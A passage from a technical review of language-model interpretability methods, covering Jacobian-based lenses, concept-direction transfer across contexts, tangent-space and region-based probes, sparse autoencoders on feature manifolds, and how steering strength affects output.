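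Golden acknowledges that the reconstruction fails for inputs near the original one, and that every new text needs new matrices. "Locally linear" in the paper's title therefore means linear at one input. This doesn't imply any of the four claims about concepts, not even pointwise linearity. An exact reconstruction is also no evidence that the model is close to linear around x, because for any nonzero x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y exactly.

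### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for directions that work across many contexts. A Jacobian from one prompt, they argue, mixes a model's general tendency to put a concept into words with the use it is making of the concept in that prompt. To isolate the general tendency, they average. For each layer, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the matrix

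J̄ = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)

over a thousand prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Here h(t) is the activation at that layer and h_final(t′) is the final activation at the same or a later position. To read an activation, they multiply it by J̄, normalize the result, and apply the unembedding matrix U, which turns final activations into token scores:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J̄h))

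The output is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Each token also has its own direction, which *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) writes as J̄ᵀu, where u is the token's row of U.

An older method, the logit lens, applies U directly, which amounts to replacing J̄ with the identity matrix. The tuned lens instead trains a map at each layer to match the model's final prediction.

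Taylor's theorem supports using a Jacobian for small changes, but the J-lens multiplies J̄ by the whole activation, so its readings need separate evidence. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues obtained much of this evidence by swapping concepts. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured the activation's coordinates along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two, and left everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. The model then answered 6 instead of 8. Over 50 questions with a similar hidden intermediate step, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

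Another experiment tested whether one direction works for many questions about the same concept. If it does, swapping "France" for "China" should change the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the size of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures occurred when the original activation had only a small component along the first concept's direction. Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words, so the evidence for a shared direction varies with the concept.

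A more conventional way to compute a concept vector is to take the activation after a request to talk about the concept and subtract the average for 100 other concepts. A combination of 16 J-lens directions typically accounted for only 6–7% of this vector's variance. When the model was asked to think of an item and name it, swapping in this small part of another item's vector put that item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping in the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. Most of the vector therefore had little effect on what the model reported, which a plot of the activations could not have revealed.

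But the effect of a direction also depends on the task. Given a passage in Spanish, the J-lens lists "Spanish" whether the model has to name the language or continue the text. Swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or say "hello" in it, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when it had to continue the passage.

### The review and a failed replication

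Anthropic invited an outside researcher to assess the method publicly. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* finds the main results convincing and replicates the core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. But it calls averaging Jacobians over ordinary text "a crude approach" that will find noisy directions, miss some concepts and produce false positives. The noise should matter more for interventions than for reading. If a direction captures only part of a concept, removing it leaves the rest behind, and pushing harder along it to compensate also amplifies its error. The larger swaps worked more often, as expected if each direction captures only part of its concept.

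The reviewer also explains why a Jacobian might do better than the tuned lens. A trained map picks up everything that correlates with a concept, including things later layers have not yet computed. A derivative measures only what would change if there were slightly more of the concept. The results in Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues fit this explanation. The tuned lens was the best of the three lenses at predicting the next token, and the J-lens was the worst. But on questions with a hidden intermediate step, removing the J-lens direction for that step changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses.

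The method may not work in small models. The forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, even when averaged over 150 sequences. In the first seven layers, the J-lens always ranked the correct answer worse than 1,000th. The small number of sequences is unlikely to be the main reason, because in Sonnet 4.5 ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues studied only large models and left open whether smaller ones have the same structure.

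### Freezing factors before averaging

Even in large models, J-lens readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless. Either those layers contain nothing for the lens to read, or the Jacobian works poorly that far from the output. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, tested the second possibility. When they compute derivatives, they hold the denominator of RMSNorm constant, freeze the nonlinear factor of the activation function, and split the derivative evenly between the two branches of each gated perceptron layer. Unlike Golden, they leave attention unchanged. They then average the derivatives as before.

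The resulting R-lens often finds concepts in much earlier layers than the J-lens does. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens lists "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first lists it at layer 14. The R-lens's advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models tested. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction for a hidden intermediate step also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction. Early layers therefore appeared empty at least partly because the J-lens missed concepts there.

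The deliberately incorrect derivative gives better directions, possibly because removing a concept's whole component from an activation is a large change, and the tangent doesn't always predict large changes best. In the Swish example, reducing x from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1.76. The frozen line predicts exactly that, while the derivative predicts 2.18. Something similar may happen in a full model, though its many layers make this hard to confirm. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply to the R-lens even for tiny steps, so the R-lens has to be justified by tests like these.

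### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) ask why the same concept direction works in some contexts and not in others. They compute a Jacobian at each activation instead of averaging. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let r be a vector with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept (for refusal, these might include "cannot" and "won't") and a 0 for every other token. The concept's total probability is then r·p.

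A small step v changes the token scores by Jv, where J is now the Jacobian of the scores. Softmax converts this into a change in the probabilities:

Δp ≈ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Jv

Taking the dot product with r gives the covariance between r and Jv over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

change in r·p ≈ σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv)

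They name these factors as follows:

- Capacity, σₚ(Jv), measures how strongly the step changes the scores of likely tokens relative to one another, whatever those tokens mean.
- Responsiveness, σₚ(r), depends only on the concept's current probability m and equals √(m(1 − m)). It is 0.5 when m is 50%, 0.1 when m is 1%, and 0.01 when m is 0.01%.
- Alignment, Corrₚ(r, Jv), runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the step favours the concept's tokens over others.

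A position with high capacity can have low alignment. For example, a difference-of-means vector for "green" could be added at different positions in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Capacity was highest at the last position, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The predicted effect on the probability of answering "green" was 3.2 times as large at the word "green" as at the last position.

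The experiments covered 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, at five depths in each model. One experiment added difference-of-means vectors to activations from 16,000 passages of web text, then compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for capacity, responsiveness and alignment. When only capacity was low, the concept's probability rose 84% less than when all three factors were high. When only responsiveness was low, it rose 95% less. Low alignment could make the concept less likely than it was before the vector was added. The product of the three factors is the first-order effect by definition, so the new finding is that finite steps follow the same pattern.

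The first-order effect also helped decide where to steer. At each new token, the predicted effect of steering was calculated for every earlier position, and steering was applied only at the best quarter of them. Compared with steering at randomly chosen positions, this improved a combined score for concept expression and fluency in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average. The predictions therefore remained informative while the model generated up to 50 tokens, even though they came from derivatives at single activations.

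### How far the small-step prediction holds

Shafran and Geva also tested the range of the approximation directly. They measured the change in the model's output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. For a small change Δz in the token scores,

KL ≈ ½ Δzᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Δz

There is no first-order term, because the divergence has its minimum at zero change. Substituting Δz = αJv gives

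KL ≈ (α²/2) vᵀGv, with G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

The quantity vᵀGv is the square of the capacity, so one Jacobian is enough to predict the KL divergence at every strength. The paper reports close agreement between the predicted and actual divergence in all four models, using 64 random unit vectors and 14 values of α from 0.3 to 128. Steered text was already losing fluency at an α of about 10, so this range covers the strengths people would use and extends well beyond them.

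This is some of the best evidence that parts of the downstream map have finite-range linearity. However, the formula predicts a divergence about 180,000 times as large at α = 128 as at α = 0.3, and over such a wide range, predictions can match the results closely overall but still be quite inaccurate at the largest α. Normalization makes some error there likely. In Llama-3-8B, a perpendicular step of 128 would turn an activation of average length by 85°, and the error in the Jacobian's prediction for RMSNorm would be 91% of the predicted change.

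G has large values in only a few directions. To count them, Shafran and Geva divide the square of the sum of G's eigenvalues by the sum of their squares, which gives 10 if ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. The median count was between 23 and 47 in the four models, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Only about a tenth of a random step's length lies in a subspace of that size, so a random step of 128 moves the activation by about 13 within it. Difference-of-means directions had 90% more capacity than random ones, which implies a KL divergence 3.6 times as large at the same α. The approximation could therefore fail at smaller steps along concept directions than along random ones.

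(The figure of 1% doesn't mean that the other dimensions have no effect. If 20 eigenvalues equal 1 and 4,000 equal 0.001, the formula gives 29, but the small ones still make up a sixth of the total.)

The KL divergence measures how much the output distribution changes, but not which tokens become more or less likely. A long step could change the output by the predicted amount while favouring different tokens from those the Jacobian predicts, so the result doesn't show that a concept's probability rises as predicted.

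### The best direction changes with the context

If the Jacobian at one activation predicts the effects of long steps, one might expect nearby contexts to share a concept direction. Shafran and Geva found that they mostly don't. For eight neutral texts per concept, they calculated the direction with the highest possible alignment at each activation:

v* ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)r

where λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. This is not quite the direction that raises the concept fastest per unit of length. It is the direction whose effect on the token scores is most specific to the concept.

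In early layers, the best directions for one concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers they became more similar to each other than directions for different concepts were, but in most models their average cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. Cosine similarity could exaggerate the difference, because the inverse of G magnifies components that barely affect the output. Two directions could therefore have a low cosine similarity and still affect the output in nearly the same way.

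A transfer test avoids this problem by taking the best direction from one context, measuring its alignment in another, and dividing by the highest alignment possible there. If we ignore λ, this ratio is the cosine between the two directions' effects on the token scores, so components with no effect don't count. The ratio averaged below 0.1 in early layers and never exceeded 0.4. If a shared direction means that one context's best direction is also close to the best in another, these concepts are far from having one.

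This is compatible with the long range of the KL predictions because the KL test moves the activation h along a straight line with the text held fixed, while the transfer test also changes the text. Later attention layers use the other positions in the text, so a different text gives a different downstream map.

The probabilities p change too, and this would alter the best direction even if J were the same everywhere. For the concept "green things", the best direction raises "emerald" relative to "ruby" where those are the likely next words, and "grass" relative to "sand" where those are likely. These directions differ even if the same linear map takes activations to scores in both cases. The low similarity therefore does not measure curvature alone. Separating the causes would require comparing different activations while holding the surrounding text and the probabilities fixed.

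Skifstad and colleagues' finding that a layer's Jacobians are strongly correlated across activations is compatible with this, because they compared single layers. The path from an early layer to the output combines many layers, so small differences can build up along it. This would also explain why the best directions agree more closely near the end of the model.

### What averaging keeps and loses

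Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe the J-lens as "trading exactness on any one prompt for a fixed, context-independent map". Averaging the Jacobians keeps what they have in common and cancels much of what varies, so the trade is better when the common part is larger.

If a large number of unit vectors, one for each context, have an average pairwise cosine of 0.2, their mean has length √0.2 ≈ 0.45, which is also its average cosine with the individual vectors. The mean is therefore much closer in direction to a typical context's vector than another context's vector is, though still far from it. If sensitivity were the same everywhere, the same calculation would turn a transfer ratio of 0.4 into 0.63. The J-lens averages Jacobians rather than the vectors v*, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they show how an average direction can work fairly often even when the best directions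 in any two contexts have little in common.

Averaging across contexts is most misleading when the effect of a direction changes sign. Suppose a step towards "positive" raises the probability of praise by one unit in plain sentences and lowers it by one unit after "not". If a quarter of the contexts contain "not", the average effect is 0.5, which is half the true size in most contexts and has the wrong sign in the rest. If half of them contain "not", the average is zero, even though the step has an effect in every context.

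Averaging also loses information about where along a path the slope is concentrated. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues replaced the input vector for a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved roughly in proportion to the mixture. In layers from about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near one country's activation and then switched sharply to the other's. The derivative along such a path is small almost everywhere and very large at the switch, so the average describes neither part. This switch is in the middle layers' response to the input, but Janiak and colleagues found similar jumps in the output.

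Unusual prompts can also distort the average, because a few very large Jacobians can outweigh many ordinary ones. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues got similar results using medians instead of means, so this doesn't seem to be a serious problem for the J-lens.

Shafran and Geva's method for improving linear probes suggests that averages can be more useful for finding a subspace than for finding one direction. They averaged G over many texts and positions, took the 128 directions with the largest eigenvalues, and trained each probe using only those directions. A typical context has far fewer than 128 sensitive directions, so the subspace has room for directions that matter in different contexts. These causal probes improved the median steering score over ordinary probes by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Their median concept detection accuracy was 90.4%, compared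 with 93.8% for ordinary probes.

The gains are large partly because ordinary probes steer poorly. Difference-of-means vectors, which need no Jacobians, often did about as well as the causal probes. A causal probe avoids directions that rarely affect the output, but it is still a single direction for all contexts, while the best direction changes from one text to the next.

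## Fitting directions region by region

If a concept's best direction changes from one context to another, researchers can fit several directions and use each one only near the activations it was fitted to. Some compute a tangent space at each activation. Others divide activations into regions, train a separate probe for each value of a concept, or look for groups of sparse-autoencoder features that together cover a curve. All of these methods describe the activation manifold. They give evidence about the downstream map only when researchers also change activations and observe the output.

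### Estimating a tangent space

The standard method is local principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which an activation's nearest neighbours vary most. Choosing the neighbourhood size is difficult. *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* (2025) explains that noise can corrupt the estimate in a small neighbourhood, while the manifold's curvature biases it in a large one.

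Both problems arise on the weekday circle of radius R = 10. Suppose the neighbours spread evenly along the circle up to a distance a on either side of Monday. Their variance along the tangent is about a²/3. Their variance in the radial direction is about a⁴/(45R²), because the circle departs from its tangent by about s²/(2R) at a distance s. If noise adds a variance of σ² in every direction, PCA finds the tangent reliably only when a²/3 is well above σ². But the radial variance grows as a⁴, so a wider neighbourhood looks less like a line.

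For data without noise, *Tangent space estimation for smooth embeddings of Riemannian manifolds* (2012) shows that neighbourhood size should be inversely proportional to curvature. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation* (2011) shows that the right size also depends on the noise and the manifold's dimension. Curvature, noise and dimension can all vary from place to place, so a fixed number of neighbours may suit one part of a manifold but not another.

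The number of directions kept also matters. Mackey and colleagues use 128 neighbours and keep enough directions to account for 99% of the neighbours' variance. On the weekday circle, a 99% rule starts to include the radial direction once *a* exceeds about 3.9, which is less than half the distance to Tuesday. Monday's activation is radial, so the estimated tangent space would then contain all of it, and a test that measures how much of an activation lies in its own tangent space would classify the circle as straight.

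Their other estimate, the pushforward, uses derivatives to calculate how small changes in the input change the activation. They take the directions in which similar tokens' input vectors vary, for the current token and the 15 before it, and keep the strongest of the resulting changes in the activation. The pushforward may miss some shapes, including the weekday circle, because these shapes appear only in the middle layers, among activations from real text.

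The two estimates can differ greatly. In the language model OLMo-2 7B, their overlap was about 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected between random subspaces and 1 means one subspace contains the other.

### Separating straight and curved components

Mackey and colleagues checked whether projecting activations onto the tangent space separates straight features from circular ones. Their small network adds numbers modulo 53 and reproduces a sparse list. It placed each number a on two circles, at angles of 2π·10a/53 and 2π·19a/53. The circles took up four dimensions of the 16-dimensional residual stream, and the list took up eight others.

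When each activation was replaced with its projection onto the pushforward tangent space, the network still reproduced the list almost perfectly, but its addition fell to chance. Projecting onto the normal space instead preserved addition but ruined the network's reproduction of the list. The projections therefore separated components that the network uses for different tasks. The conditions were favourable, though, because the network had enough dimensions to keep the two tasks perpendicular and its curves were nearly perfect circles.

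In language models, researchers don't know in advance which features are straight. Mackey and colleagues therefore used the J-lens, which reads words from an activation with an averaged Jacobian, on the tangent and normal parts separately. They tested it on six kinds of task, including two-step factual questions, arithmetic, translation and rhyming. In each task they recorded how highly the lens ranked words for relevant concepts, such as an intermediate answer. The table gives the median rank, averaged over the six tasks, with pushforward tangent spaces (lower is better):

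| Model | Whole activation | Tangent part | Normal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 462 | 137 | 9,609 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 251 | 170 | 528 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 24 | 19 | 279 |

Most of the readable content was in the tangent part, and in Qwen, removing the normal part made it much easier to read. The evidence from OLMo is weaker, because the median rank improved but the share of cases with a relevant word in the top ten fell from 51% to 42%. With PCA tangent spaces, OLMo's tangent part did about as well as the whole activation, but this is very weak evidence because the tangent part contained about 98% of the activation.

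Arithmetic was an exception. Intermediate results in calculations were easier to read from the normal part of OLMo's activation than from the whole activation, while in LLaMA either projection made them harder to read. This fits the evidence that models represent numbers with circles and helices. Because the J-lens has one fixed direction for each word, it may read straight features better than curved ones, which would make the tangent part look more important in the other tasks than it is.

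Mackey and colleagues then projected the Jacobians instead of the activations. A J-lens built only from the tangent parts did much worse than the full lens, although they had expected it to work well because it ignores directions that lead off the manifold. Much of the full lens's accuracy came from the normal parts, which a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs does not determine. In later layers, the tangent parts increasingly cancelled when averaged, as one would expect if the tangent space turns from one activation to the next. Noise may explain some of the gap between the two lenses, because the tangent version kept improving in Qwen as they averaged over more text.

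### A centre and local directions for each region

Estimating a tangent space at every activation produces as many local descriptions as there are activations. A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) uses a fixed number of regions instead. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model an activation in region k as

h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here μₖ is the region's centre, the ten columns of Wₖ are its local directions, and z is the position along those directions. Each region is a Gaussian cloud, long in a few directions and thin in the rest. Training adjusts the clouds to make 100 million recorded activations as probable as possible. The fitted model gives the probability that a new activation belongs to each region. Shafran and colleagues trained versions with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

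Rotating the columns of Wₖ within the subspace they span leaves the cloud unchanged, so only the subspace is meaningful. It need not be tangent to the curve of any particular concept. For example, one region in Llama contains activations for the word "National", and its local directions describe how the word's context varies, separating historic registers, sports leagues and government committees. A region for "Monday" could likewise capture differences between sentences about Monday without capturing the direction from Monday to Tuesday.

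Broad concepts tend to span several regions. In Llama, for example, separate regions for emotions such as happiness and surprise lie close together. GPT-5-mini compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours and judged that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three.

Shafran and colleagues tested the regions on a localization benchmark. The aim is to find the part of an activation that carries one variable, such as a city's continent, so that swapping this part between prompts changes the model's answers in the right way. They compared MFA with sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features and with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn one linear subspace for all inputs. Accuracy in per cent was as follows, with Gemma first and Llama second:

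| Variable | SAE features | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 / 70.6 | 85.7 / 81.6 | 84.2 / 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9 / 56.8 | 64.0 / 67.3 | 69.7 / 69.1 |
| Country | 56.1 / 57.6 | 60.0 / 62.8 | 67.7 / 64.1 |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 64.9 / 65.6 | 80.2 / 70.5 | 92.0 / 91.7 |

MFA beat SAE features in every comparison, but DAS beat MFA in six of the eight. So a single subspace for all inputs was often the better description when researchers had labels to find it with.

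When Shafran and colleagues dropped the local directions in Gemma and used only the region centres, accuracy on continents, languages and countries hardly changed, so it was enough to know which region an activation was in. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 80% to 39%, so that variable did depend on variation within regions.

To steer, they move an activation part of the way towards a centre:

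h′ = (1 − α)h + αμₖ, with α between 0 and 1

They compared this with adding SAE features or difference-of-means vectors while the model continued the prompt "I think that". They tried 15 strengths for each method, and GPT-4o-mini rated the texts for fluency and the intended concept. At the best strength, MFA's median score was roughly double the others' in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, though its results were weaker at Llama's layer 8. Prompting and a method that learns directions from labelled examples both beat all of these.

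This comparison did not use the local directions. MFA may have done well because a step towards a centre can't overshoot. At α = 1 it ends at the average of a cluster of natural activations, while an added vector has no natural endpoint. The MFA regions and the SAE features also represented different concepts, and some may have been easier to express than others.

### A probe for each value

Sarfati and colleagues fit a separate probe direction for each value of a continuous concept. In their experiment with normally distributed numbers, the concept is the distribution's mean. At each layer, they trained a classifier to distinguish nine means between 300 and 700. It scores each mean μᵢ with a dot product wᵢ·h and picks the mean with the highest score. Julian Yocum and colleagues proposed this method in 2025. They call a family of such directions a linear field probe when the directions vary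 smoothly with the value.

The classifiers were 87% accurate in the first layer and 99% in the last. Directions for neighbouring means were similar, and they grew steadily less similar as the means moved apart. A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 was also less accurate on pairs further along, which Sarfati and colleagues take as a sign of curvature.

A straight line could produce both patterns. Suppose the activations were h = c + μu, where u and c are perpendicular and have length one. The directions

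wᵢ = μᵢu − (μᵢ²/2)c

would identify every mean perfectly, because wᵢ·h = μᵢμ − μᵢ²/2 is highest for the μᵢ closest to μ. These directions turn steadily as μᵢ increases, although the activations don't curve. A probe with a fixed threshold between 300 and 350 would also fail to separate 400 from 450, since both are above the threshold. Sarfati and colleagues themselves stress that the probes describe how to read a value, not where the activations lie. The plotted activations are better evidence that the manifold curves.

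The probes also provided another way to steer the model. Adding the fixed direction w₇₀₀ − w₃₀₀ raised the mean of the model's predictions but pushed their standard deviation away from the correct value of 100, much as adding the difference between average activations had. Letting the direction change with the target mean, along a smooth path through the probe directions, kept the standard deviation closer to 100 for means between about 300 and 500. Following a curve through the average activations also kept the predictions close to the right shape.

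The failure of straight steering here is a little surprising. Sarfati and colleagues moved from one average to the other in the last layer, where only normalization and the conversion to token scores and probabilities remain. If the predictions were exactly normal, the score of a number x would be −(x − μ)²/(2·100²) plus a constant. The average of two such parabolas, centred on 300 and 700, is a parabola of the same width centred on 500. The halfway point would therefore have the correct spread, and normalization would, if anything, make it narrower. The excess spread must come from places where the model's predictions are not quite normal, probably the far tails, since 700 is four standard deviations from 300. So the curvature that matters in this test may depend on very small probabilities, which have little effect on the predictions at either end.

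The mean and the standard deviation also interact. Starting from a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, Sarfati and colleagues measured how the activation moved when only one of them changed. Adding the two displacements did not give the right activation for a change in both. The displacement for a higher mean therefore depends on the standard deviation, so a single family of directions for the mean would not be enough.

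### Covering a curve with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder fits thousands of fixed directions at once and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them, with nonnegative coefficients. Training can produce features that are active only on one part of a curve, even though the autoencoder has no built-in regions.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle of radius one. Four features, pointing along the positive and negative axes, can reconstruct the circle exactly, but SAEs with 8 or 24 features reached a slightly lower loss by giving each feature a shorter arc. Shorter arcs reduce the training penalty, which grows with the sum of the coefficients. For evenly spaced features and exact reconstruction, this sum averages 1.27 with 4 features, 1.05 with 8 and 1.01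 with 24.

These features point from the centre of the circle towards a patch of it, so they are not tangent to it. On the weekday circle, increasing a "Monday" feature at Monday pushes the activation straight outwards and brings it no closer to Tuesday. Moving along the circle requires reducing one feature while increasing the next. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that this is why steering with single SAE features is often ineffective or brittle.

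They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and the same group is active everywhere on it.
- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own part of the manifold, with little overlap.
- **Dilution:** many features overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

In synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, four of them present in each example, the SAE captured the manifolds best when it used about four features per example, and using more led to dilution. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found dilution there too. Reconstructions of manifolds such as weekdays, years and temperatures kept improving well after the features outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupies. Each feature added roughly one straight piece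 to the reconstruction. Among the features for years, some followed the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others followed the decade.

Feature directions matched poorly between different SAEs, but the features' combined activity gave very similar coordinates on a given manifold. Another training run can divide the same curve differently, which is a reason not to read much into any one local direction.

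Engels and colleagues had discovered the weekday circle by grouping features with similar directions, but this method can miss features on distant parts of a manifold, which may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped features by which ones are active together, using the Ising model, originally a model of magnetism. It gives each pair of features a positive coupling if they tend to be active together and a negative one if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. Strong couplings of either sign suggest a shared manifold. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, along with an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call it a workaround, because many features respond to several things at once.

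The number of flat pieces needed to cover a manifold accurately grows rapidly with its dimension. A flat piece of width a misses the manifold by an amount proportional to a²/R, where R is the radius of curvature. Halving the width takes twice as many pieces on a curve, four times as many on a surface, and about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) found a matching pattern in SAEs trained on 150 synthetic manifolds. The manifold's dimension determined how quickly extra features reduced the error, and its curvature determined how much error remained in the largest SAEs. Across 844 SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the geometry of a layer's activations predicted the benefit of extra features better than its depth did. The Gemma evidence is correlational, so other properties of the layers could contribute.

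Using many features to cover one manifold may also leave fewer for other concepts. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts because most of its features went to a single common manifold. But when they let the distance from the centre vary in their toy data, SAEs soon stopped adding features to the manifold. The weekday shape that Engels and colleagues found varies in this way, since it is closer to a cone than a circle. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is typical of real models.

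SAEs can add pieces from several manifolds, which gives them a clear advantage over methods that assign each activation to a region. If a text's activation depends on both a day and a month, an SAE can cover every combination with 7 + 12 = 19 features, while a region-based method needs 7 × 12 = 84 regions. This may be why an MFA that Bhalla and colleagues trained for comparison explained only about 55% of the variance in Llama's activations, while the SAEs they kept for their main analysis explained more than 85%. However, Sarfati and colleagues' result for the mean and standard deviation suggests that the contributions of two concepts don't always add this simply.

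*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) combines sums with local subspaces by training directions in blocks. Each block spans a small subspace that can contain a curve. In vision models, the recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions, and the blocks described activations more compactly than single directions did.

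## What happens as the steering coefficient grows

In a typical steering sweep, the concept first becomes more common as α grows, and then the text becomes incoherent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives much of this pattern from a model whose token scores are exactly linear in α. The incoherence may therefore not be due to curvature, even though a long enough straight step leaves any curved manifold.

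### A model with linear scores

The simplified model stores one vector h for each context and, with no layers in between, multiplies it by a matrix U to get the token scores. Concepts are non-overlapping sets of tokens. Each context belongs to one concept, and a token is more likely after a context from its own concept. The model has learned the next-token probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the mean h of contexts with the target concept minus the mean h of contexts without it.

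Adding αv changes the score of each token z by αM(z), apart from a shift that is the same for all tokens and has no effect. Here M(z) is the average log-probability of z after contexts with the concept, minus its average after contexts without it. The steered probability is therefore

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

and its slope is

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) (M(z) − M̄(α))

where M̄(α) is the average of M over the steered distribution. Raising α moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so this average keeps rising. A token becomes more likely while its own M is above the average, and less likely once the average overtakes it. Only the tokens with the highest M rise throughout, and only those with the lowest M fall throughout.

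A made-up example with three possible next tokens shows the effect. Let M be 0 for "the", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "ecstatic":

| α | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | "happy" or "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 26% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 57% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 87% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% | 97% |

"Happy" peaks at α = 2.25 and then loses probability to "ecstatic". The concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for target concepts in general. They also prove that tokens outside the target concept peak at a smaller α than tokens inside it, and that the α at which each token peaks depends on the context. No single coefficient is therefore best for every prompt, even in this model.

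The third prediction is that cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, grows by ½Var(M)α² for small α, where the variance is averaged over contexts. The increase has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already minimizes cross-entropy. In the example, the formula gives an increase of 0.059 at α = 1, but the true increase is 0.088, so the quadratic approximation is accurate only over a short range of α.

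This model has no curved activation manifold, and its scores are a linear function of its activations. The only nonlinear step is softmax, which makes the token probabilities sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. A token probability that rises and then falls is therefore not by itself evidence of curvature.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven transformers, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and on twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 passages expressing each concept. To compute the steering vector in the main experiments, they took the tested model's average activation on these passages and subtracted its average activation on 500 passages it had written from an empty prompt. When steering, they added this vector at every prompt position.

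To test the rise and fall, they tracked the eight tokens most likely at α = 200. Most rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a token among the most likely at α = 200 has almost certainly risen at some point. At middle and late layers the tokens usually fitted the concept ("happiness" and "laughter" for joy), but at early layers many were unrelated to it.

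The theory predicts that the tokens with the highest M dominate at large α. This held for steering at the final layer but generally not at intermediate layers, which is evidence that the layers after the steered one do more than pass on a linear shift.

Concept probability was estimated from 32 sampled completions of each of 12 prompts at every steering strength, with Gemma 3 12B judging whether the concept was present. Most curves were roughly S-shaped. Steering at early layers gave more erratic results, and the curves for lying were less clean than those for joy. Some curves dipped partway up, sometimes because a punctuation mark had become the most likely token. In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for "evil" dipped largely because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil at low strengths, which produced an early spike. A stricter judge prompt removed most of that spike.

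The original prompt told the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense. So at large α, the text can be gibberish even when the concept probability is high.

As predicted, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 and levelled off at large α in both directions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance", but they assume perfect training. In a real model, a small step in one direction could reduce the loss slightly.

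### The limit of an infinite coefficient

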